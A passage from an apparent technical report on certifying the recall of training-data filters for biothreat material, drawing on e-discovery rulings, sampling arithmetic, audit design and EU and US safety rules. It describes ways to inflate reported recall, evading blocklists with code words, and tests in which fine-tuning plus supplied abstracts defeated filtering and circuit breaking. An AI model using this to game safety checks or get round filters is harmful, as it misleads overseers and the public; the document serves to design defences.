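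Favro also noticed that Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, which put many emails from outside the relevant period into the leftover pile. Adding irrelevant documents lowers elusion without improving the search. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more query, which had 18 unique hits, because reading so few documents was clearly not too burdensome.

O2COOL's searches succeeded because it knew which names to look for. An evaluator who could query the documents a filter kept might find misses with as little effort, for example by searching for a pathogen's nickname. Finding none in such a search would not put an upper limit on how many the filter missed.

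### Recall or elusion in a case against OpenAI

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright case that authors brought over the use of their books to train language models, the parties disagreed about whether to validate searches by recall or by elusion. They also disagreed about the sample, for which the plaintiffs wanted "98% +/-2%" and OpenAI wanted "95% +/-5%", according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

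These confidence levels and margins of error only determine how many documents someone has to read. The survey formula used earlier requires about 3,383 documents for 98% confidence with a margin of 2 points, and 385 for 95% confidence with a margin of 5 points. The margin applies to the share of sampled documents that are relevant. For a sample from a discard pile of a million documents, a margin of 2 points is 20,000 documents in either direction.

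Neither sample would be large enough to certify a filter. Suppose an evaluator of the invented corpus reads that many kept documents and finds no misses, and already knows that the filter removed 380,000 target documents:

| Proposal | Kept documents read | Most misses at 95% confidence | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 385 | 3.07 million | 11% |
| Plaintiffs | 3,383 | 351,000 | 52% |

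Magistrate Judge Robert Illman imposed neither proposal. He ordered each side to take reasonable steps to validate its review, explain those steps and its choice of confidence level for the sample, and disclose its "end-to-end recall", the share of all responsive documents in the collection that its whole process identified. Documents missed by the search terms therefore lower this figure. He also required each side to reveal its search terms but wouldn't let the other side help choose them, since that could cause endless disputes.

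End-to-end recall is the right figure for judging a search, but the order set no minimum statistical precision for the estimate. A party could comply with a figure from a very small sample, and the other side would have to ask how that party had calculated it.

### What the other side may see

Most requesting parties have no automatic right even to this much. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) note that one of the most contentious questions in technology-assisted review is whether a party must disclose its training and validation documents, including irrelevant ones. Courts often start from the Sedona Conference principle that the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own files.

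*Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020) is a typical application. After the two sides had spent two years negotiating rules for the search, the city announced that it would use a classifier to review the emails that matched the agreed keywords. The plaintiffs wanted the city to either read every matching email or hand them all over (Mayer Brown, 2020). The court refused to require this because the city had named its software and explained how it would validate the results, which the court considered transparent enough.

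Courts have ordered more disclosure when the requesting party could point to a specific problem or an agreement that the other side had broken:

| Case | Information sought | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017) | Random samples of rejected documents | Ordered | The plaintiffs had found signs of labelling errors |
| *Entrata v. Yardi* (2018) | The full method and results of a classifier review | Refused | No specific deficiency, and a late request |
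| *Kaye v. New York City Health and Hospitals* (2020) | The search terms and a review of the culling process | Refused | No specific deficiency |
| *Valsartan* (2020) | 5,000 documents that the classifier had rejected | Ordered | The defendant hadn't disclosed its classifier in time |
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) | End-to-end recall | Ordered | The judge was settling the rules for the search |
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026) | Elusion estimates and an error rate | Refused | No specific deficiency |

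*Schulte*, the most recent of these decisions, concerns a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR. The plaintiffs, who subscribe to LinkedIn's premium service, accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn narrowed its documents with search terms, then used the tool to decide which of the remaining ones were responsive. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search-term step and make LinkedIn disclose several figures about the tool's performance. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied both requests in an order signed on June 30, 2026, as eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports.

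She treated generative AI as a form of technology-assisted review, so the usual rules applied. LinkedIn had disclosed that it would use such a tool, as the case's existing order required. According to DLA Piper (2026), the only deficiency the plaintiffs had identified was that the tool would review as many as 204,444 documents, and the court found that insufficient. The court rejected the request for elusion estimates and an error rate as "discovery on discovery", meaning an investigation of how the other side searched instead of what it found (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*).

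ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the order in *Schulte* sets no precedent and depends on the facts of the case. An order from the same federal district, in *Tremblay*, did require disclosure of recall. Timing probably explains much of the difference. The parties in *Tremblay* were still arguing about the rules for their searches, so the judge could add a requirement to disclose recall. In *Schulte*, the rules were already in place and didn't require it.

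Parties can also agree to exchange their AI prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates, as both sides did in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts that case with *Schulte*.

### The arguments for and against disclosure

Producing parties object mainly to the cost. In *County of Cook v. Bank of America* (2019), the defendants already used a classifier, but they still had 36 lawyers working full time for three months and expected to pay their technology supplier more than $1.3 million. Holland & Knight (2026) argue that generative AI hasn't made discovery free, and that companies adopt it to reduce their costs rather than to expand the search. The parties can also dispute every extra figure, which delays the case.

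They also object to handing over samples of rejected documents, because most of those documents are irrelevant and the rules give an opponent no general right to see irrelevant files. In the Biomet case, the judge was puzzled that the plaintiffs thought he had the authority to order it. How lawyers train a classifier may also reveal their legal strategy, which courts protect.

Requesting parties reply that the rule is circular because they have to show that something is missing to get the figures, but they often need the figures to show it. The airline plaintiffs discovered that the precision figure was wrong only because an agreement entitled them to the sample results. O2COOL knew about the two documents in Deal Genius's sample only because a court order required Deal Genius to disclose them.

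Courts have sometimes acted on other evidence. In a second dispute about chicken prices, the plaintiffs noticed that a company outside the lawsuit had produced few emails, although the defendants had produced many that involved it. The court ordered the company to explain how it had selected its documents. In *Winfield*, the judge privately examined 20 documents and found that the city had labelled five incorrectly. She still considered the classifier sound, but ordered the city to provide samples of rejected documents.

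Evidence like this can expose an obvious gap, but it would rarely distinguish a recall of 60% from one of 80%. On that question, the requesting parties have the stronger argument. The objection about cost applies to drawing and reading new samples, but it is much weaker when a party has already calculated its recall and only has to reveal the number, the sample sizes and the counts. Revealing these figures also discloses no irrelevant documents.

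### How a litigant can improve the number

A party may be able to manipulate even a recall figure that it has to disclose. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) examine how technology-assisted review could be abused and propose reforms, especially metrics that measure its quality more fully. They argue that lawyers can protect the process without handing control of it to engineers. Their chapter *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* places the problem in a longer tradition of lawyers burying opponents in irrelevant paper or interpreting requests in an absurdly technical way.

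The court cases suggest several ways to raise reported recall without finding another relevant document. The simplest is to measure recall only among documents that matched the search terms, which raises it from 49% to 70% in Grossman's example. A party can also wrongly mark irrelevant documents as responsive. Doing this with 14,000 documents would raise its reported recall for the classifier stage to 63,000 / 84,000, or 75%.

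The blind test in the chicken case would detect this. The lawyer would confirm about 389 of 500 documents drawn from the accepted pile, and scaling up would correct the count to about 49,000. An elusion test would not detect it, because it uses the number of accepted documents without checking it.

A party can also lower the estimate of how many relevant documents remain by labelling borderline ones irrelevant, and each label matters more when the sample contains few relevant documents. If Deal Genius had labelled one of its two relevant documents irrelevant, the estimate would have fallen from about 530 to 265. Blind labelling makes it harder to favour one pile over another, but a lawyer who works for the producing party can still apply a narrow definition of relevance to every document.

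Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so it can be high even when a search misses the most important evidence or a filter misses severely harmful documents in a training corpus. Gilbert's order and Francis's rulings therefore require the parties to consider the content of the missed documents, although a sample of a few thousand might include none of the important ones.

A developer reporting on a filter could make each of these choices, deliberately or by accident. It could leave out the blocklist, count harmless removed documents as catches, resolve borderline labels in the filter's favour, or report one figure for material of very different severity.

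### Developers without an opponent

A company in a lawsuit may benefit if its search misses a damaging email, whereas a developer gains nothing from leaving a weapons protocol in its training data. Their incentives are more alike in measuring recall. Both pay for the search and for checking it, and both benefit from reporting a high figure. A developer that cites its filter to justify releasing a model has a reason to choose a test the filter is likely to pass, and to publish a different figure if the result is disappointing.

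In court, a lawyer must sign the discovery response and can face penalties for doing so without a reasonable inquiry. The opponent sees the documents produced, often knows who wrote to whom, and can ask a judge for more. Nobody outside a developer has that access or recourse by default. An outside evaluator usually sees neither the documents the filter removed nor those it kept, and so can't notice gaps or run a search like O2COOL's. If the developer made an arithmetic error like the airline defendant's, outsiders would have no sample results from which to correct it.

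An opposing party can't always check a recall figure. The airline plaintiffs and O2COOL could check their opponents' figures because an agreement or order required disclosure of the sample results. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* had no such provision and received no sample results. An evaluator who first asks for a filter's sample results after the model's release would be in the same position, but with no judge to appeal to.

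## Writing the certificate and keeping it valid

A developer can avoid such disputes by publishing the sample results with the recall figure, so an outsider can repeat the calculation. The certificate also has to identify exactly what the evaluator tested, because a bound for one corpus and one filter doesn't carry over to others.

### What the certificate has to state

| Item | What to state | What could go wrong without it |
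|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Version, number of documents and a fingerprint | The developer could train on different data |
| Filter | Version of every stage, including any blocklist, and the score threshold | A later, weaker filter could inherit the certificate |
| Definition | The written definition of target material, with rulings on borderline cases | Outsiders couldn't tell what the filter was supposed to catch |
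| Sampling | The list of documents the evaluator drew from (the sampling frame), the sample sizes and the random seed | The sample could leave out everything a blocklist let through |
| Labels | Who labelled the documents, with what instructions, and what they knew about each one | Labelling errors could hide misses |
| Tests | Every certification test, including failures | A lucky pass could follow several failures |
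| Result | The counts from each sample, the bound, its confidence level and any division of the permitted error | Nobody could check the arithmetic |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole corpus. Changing a single document changes the string, but the string doesn't reveal any text. A list with a separate fingerprint for every kept document would reveal more. If the corpus came from a public web crawl, anyone could compare the list with the crawl and work out which pages the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution, even though they were filtering out a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

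A computer generates the sample from a number called the random seed, so anyone with the corpus and the seed can draw the same sample again. The evaluator should take the seed from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery, after the developer has published the fingerprint. Otherwise the developer could privately try seeds until one gave a clean sample. If the kept pile held 20,000 misses, about one seed in 20 would give a clean sample of 59,300 documents.

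A certificate for the invented corpus could read as follows, using the two samples from the earlier worked example:

> This certificate covers corpus version 3, whose fingerprint the developer published on 1 March. Filter version 12, at a score threshold of 0.2, removed 4 million of the corpus's 400 million documents. Target material is anything that meets the attached definition. On 8 March an outside evaluator, using that day's national lottery numbers as the seed, drew 10,000 documents from the removed pile and 396,000 from the kept pile. Experts labelled them all without knowing which pile each came from, and found 950 target documents in the removed sample and 20 in the kept sample. With 95% confidence, at most 29,400 target documents remain in the kept pile and the filter's recall is at least 92%. Before labelling began, the evaluator divided the 5% error allowance into 4.5 percentage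 points for the kept pile and 0.5 for the removed pile. These limits assume correct labels. If the experts recognised only four-fifths of the target documents in the kept sample, the limits would be 36,800 documents and 90%. This was the only certification test of any version of the filter.

The counts give an estimated recall of 95% and an estimated 20,000 misses, but the developer can certify only the weaker figures. If a safety case allowed 25,000 misses, the developer would not have shown that this filter meets the limit, although it probably does.

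### Fixing the filter before anyone opens the labels

The developer has to finish the filter before seeing any certification labels. Suppose the developer in the invented corpus example reads the 20 misses in the sample and adds a rule that catches only those 20 documents. The same sample now contains no misses, and the usual formula would put recall above 99%. But the kept pile still holds 19,980 target documents, so true recall is still about 95%.

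Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make this separation a condition of all their guarantees. The developer can still build the filter in any way, and can read misses, add rules and adjust thresholds as often as necessary on a separate set of labels. The evaluator can also use previous labels to choose each certification document, if they fixed the selection rule in advance and have established that it is valid.

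After a failed test, the developer can use the opened labels to improve the filter, but the evaluator can't use them to certify the new version. Keeping the labels secret and reporting only "failed" doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result still reveals some information about the misses. The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh random sample for every new version.

Fresh samples make each test valid on its own, but the chance that a bad version gets through still grows with each attempt. To keep that chance at 5% across the whole series, the evaluator can set an error budget before the first test and divide it among the attempts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention this approach, known as error spending, as a more elaborate option.

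In the invented corpus, a test with an error probability of δ that must rule out 20,000 misses needs about 19,800 × ln(1/δ) kept documents, all clean. Three plans for up to three attempts compare as follows:

| Error allowed per attempt | First sample | Second | Third | Total if all three are needed | Chance that a filter with 20,000 misses passes at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 59,300 | 59,300 | 59,300 | 178,000 | 14% |
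| 1.67%, 1.67%, 1.67% | 81,100 | 81,100 | 81,100 | 243,000 | 5% |
| 4%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 63,700 | 104,900 | 104,900 | 273,500 | 5% |

The last plan suits a developer who expects to pass the first time, because the first test costs only 7% more than an ordinary one.

Splitting the budget makes sense if the developer will improve the filter between attempts, but it is a poor way to give the same filter more chances. Under the equal split, a filter with 99% recall has an 82% chance of passing at least one of the three tests, after about 152,000 labels on average. The same filter has a 93% chance of passing the single larger test described earlier.

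A developer who is unsure which version will pass can also submit several at once. With ten thresholds fixed in advance and an error of 0.5% for each, a shared sample needs about 105,000 kept documents instead of 59,300. All ten bounds then hold simultaneously, so the developer can choose a version after seeing the results, even if the limit in the safety case has changed in the meantime. The fixed-order test described earlier avoids the extra labels, but it works only for a limit set beforehand.

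### Changes that void or weaken a certificate

Lowering the score threshold after certification is safe because it can't add misses. Raising the threshold voids the certificate, but the evaluator may not have to start again. If the change returns a million documents to the kept pile, a sample of about 600 of them with no harmful documents would show that the change added fewer than 5,000 misses. But the returned documents scored just below the new threshold, so a sample of them is unlikely to be free of harmful ones.

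A new crawl needs its own sample for the same reason. Suppose 39.6 million new documents pass the filter. Ruling out 5,000 or more misses among them takes about 23,700 clean labels. The evaluator can add this limit to the old one, but if each has 95% confidence, the sum has only 90%. A developer who plans regular updates should therefore reserve part of the error budget for them.

Stricter deduplication cannot increase the number of misses, but it can lower recall by removing copies of documents that the filter had caught. In the earlier example where the removed pile held 200 pages with 1,000 copies each, keeping one copy of each page lowers recall from 95% to 90%. Looser deduplication can multiply the misses, which voids the limit on their number.

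The certificate doesn't cover text that enters training after the filter has run, such as fine-tuning data and synthetic documents, which developers generate with other models. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat papers with false information, then mixed the results into the second stage of training. They hoped to make the model more ignorant, but training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. A labeller might reasonably decide that a paper full of false facts isn't target material, so the definition should cover this case.

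A certificate can also be valid and still mislead about part of the corpus. Suppose the filter works badly in one language:

| | Target documents | Removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak language | 16,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| All other languages | 384,000 | 376,000 | 97.9% |
| Whole corpus | 400,000 | 380,000 | 95% |

If 2% of the kept pile is in that language, the evaluator's sample of 396,000 would contain about 7,900 such documents, including about 12 of the 20 misses. Listing the misses by language would reveal the problem without extra work. The same applies to file types, such as scanned documents with many recognition errors.

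Guaranteeing 95% recall within the group takes many more labels. The evaluator would have to rule out 800 misses among 7.9 million documents, which requires about 29,700 clean labels in that language. Ten groups of this size, with the 5% error divided among them, would require about 525,000 in total. A developer will probably have to choose a few groups in advance for this guarantee, such as the languages in which the classifier had the least training data, and report only counts for the rest.

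### What a valid certificate leaves open

The certificate covers only what the definition covers. O'Brien and colleagues targeted the six topics in the WMDP-Bio test, which include dual-use virology and research on viral vectors. A filter with perfect recall on those topics could still miss every document about chemical weapons.

People may also deliberately write harmful documents that score low on the filter, for instance by replacing pathogen names with code words. These documents still count as misses, and a random sample includes them in proportion to their number, so the limit holds as long as the labellers recognise them. If the labellers miss them too, the certificate overstates recall. The next crawl may contain many more such documents than the last, particularly if the people writing them know which terms are on the blocklist.

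A model might learn something dangerous from text that contains no target material. If one paper describes how to grow an organism and another describes how to dry a powder, a capable model may combine them even though neither paper meets the definition. Friedrich and colleagues' image generators apparently composed unsafe pictures from harmless parts in a similar way. Raising recall can't fix this, because there is no document for the filter to catch. Widening the definition might help, but it would also remove more ordinary science.

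Filtering also can't prevent a model from using harmful text that someone supplies later. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the biothreat papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one with it. The model received only the question in the "closed-book" version, but in the "open-book" version it also received the abstract, much as a model with a search tool could retrieve a passage from the web. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

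They then added circuit breaking, further training that disrupts the internal activity that harmful text produces in a model. These models resisted answering even when given the abstract. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking stop working, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biothreats. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore cover some of each other's weaknesses. No combination of the two resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model on biothreat papers and supplied the abstract.

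How much the open-book result matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker with a search tool could read the retrieved text without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker if the model can explain a difficult paper or adapt its method to the equipment the attacker has. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the result could even be useful, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

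### What regulators and auditors ask for

The most detailed official requirements are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that hold up under attacks such as fine-tuning. The first of its eight examples is filtering and cleaning training data. That example mentions text that might give a model undesirable tendencies, rather than weapons information. A developer can comply without filtering out either.

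A developer who does filter must describe the filter to the EU's AI Office, along with its limitations and how it meets Measure 5.1. None of the code's measures asks for the filter's recall. Several of them would still give a certificate a natural place:

- Developers must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about whether their mitigations work. A lower confidence bound on recall measures part of that uncertainty.
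- They must state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would stop holding. A raised threshold or an unfiltered batch of new data could be on that list.
- They must update their report when something seriously undermines the argument, and usually every six months for their most capable models.
- They must keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

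The code has stricter rules for tests of the finished model. For each relevant evaluation, a developer must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. The developer must also give outside evaluators access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The code has no matching rule for samples of training data, which fits its general approach of defining levels of risk mainly by what a model can do. Testing the model checks this more directly, but a test can miss knowledge that fine-tuning would bring out. Also, a developer who cites the filter as a reason for releasing weights is making a claim about the data.

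In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the published deadlines mentions training data or recall, but the minimum standards could include both if the companies choose to treat filtering as one of their controls.

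Companies also write their own safety frameworks, which describe the risks they monitor and the safeguards they will apply. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework for a hypothetical developer. It lists training-data filtering as a possible safeguard and has a separate part on whether safeguards are effective, where a developer could include a recall requirement. So far, the developers' published accounts of their filters, described earlier, contain little evidence of such a requirement.

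### A sealed sample or self-certification

Under self-certification, the developer draws the sample, employs the labellers and publishes the result. The alternative is a sealed sample, which an outside auditor draws and keeps secret from the developer. The developer first freezes the corpus and filter and publishes the fingerprint. The auditor's experts then label the sample, and the auditor publishes the counts and the bound, whether or not the filter passes.

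This makes it much harder for a developer to tune the filter to the labels, drop a failed test or settle borderline cases in the filter's favour. It doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a narrow definition, so the auditor should publish the definition with the result. It also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the certified data. For that, the auditor would need to check the fingerprint of the files that the training program reads.

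The auditor's independence also matters. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the White House accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells such audits, but the question is fair because a firm that gets much of its income from one developer has a reason to please it. The EU code's definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone who depends financially on the developer.

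The 59,300-document test would take about 200 working days of reading and cost roughly $100,000 if an expert costs $500 a day. The 406,000 labels behind the model certificate would cost nearly $700,000. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests. Developers can object that the audit costs too much, and a university group might not be able to afford it, but these sums are small for a company that trains leading models. Most of the money would go to labels that any measurement of recall needs, so a developer who certifies the filter honestly has to pay for them anyway.

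Secrecy is a stronger objection, because the contents of a training corpus are commercially valuable and publishing the blocklist would help people evade it. The auditor can deal with most of this by working on the developer's premises and leaving sensitive details out of the public certificate. The EU code already has a similar arrangement, in which the AI Office receives the full report while the public summary can omit commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

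The sample of removed documents is more dangerous to share than the sample of kept ones. In the model certificate, the kept sample contains 20 target documents among 396,000, all of which the developer was about to use for training. The removed sample contains 950 among 10,000, and a copy of it would be useful to someone planning an attack. If the developer can't safely share removed documents even with authorised readers, the auditor can sample only the kept pile and certify a limit on misses without a recall figure. For a safety case, that limit is usually more important than recall.

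A compromise that takes less work is for the developer to label the whole sample and the auditor to reread a random tenth of it. If the developer's labellers overlooked 20 misses, the auditor would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. This is a reasonable check for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict access if the filter turns out to be worse than reported. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can take back the copies, so the full sealed sample is worth the extra work.
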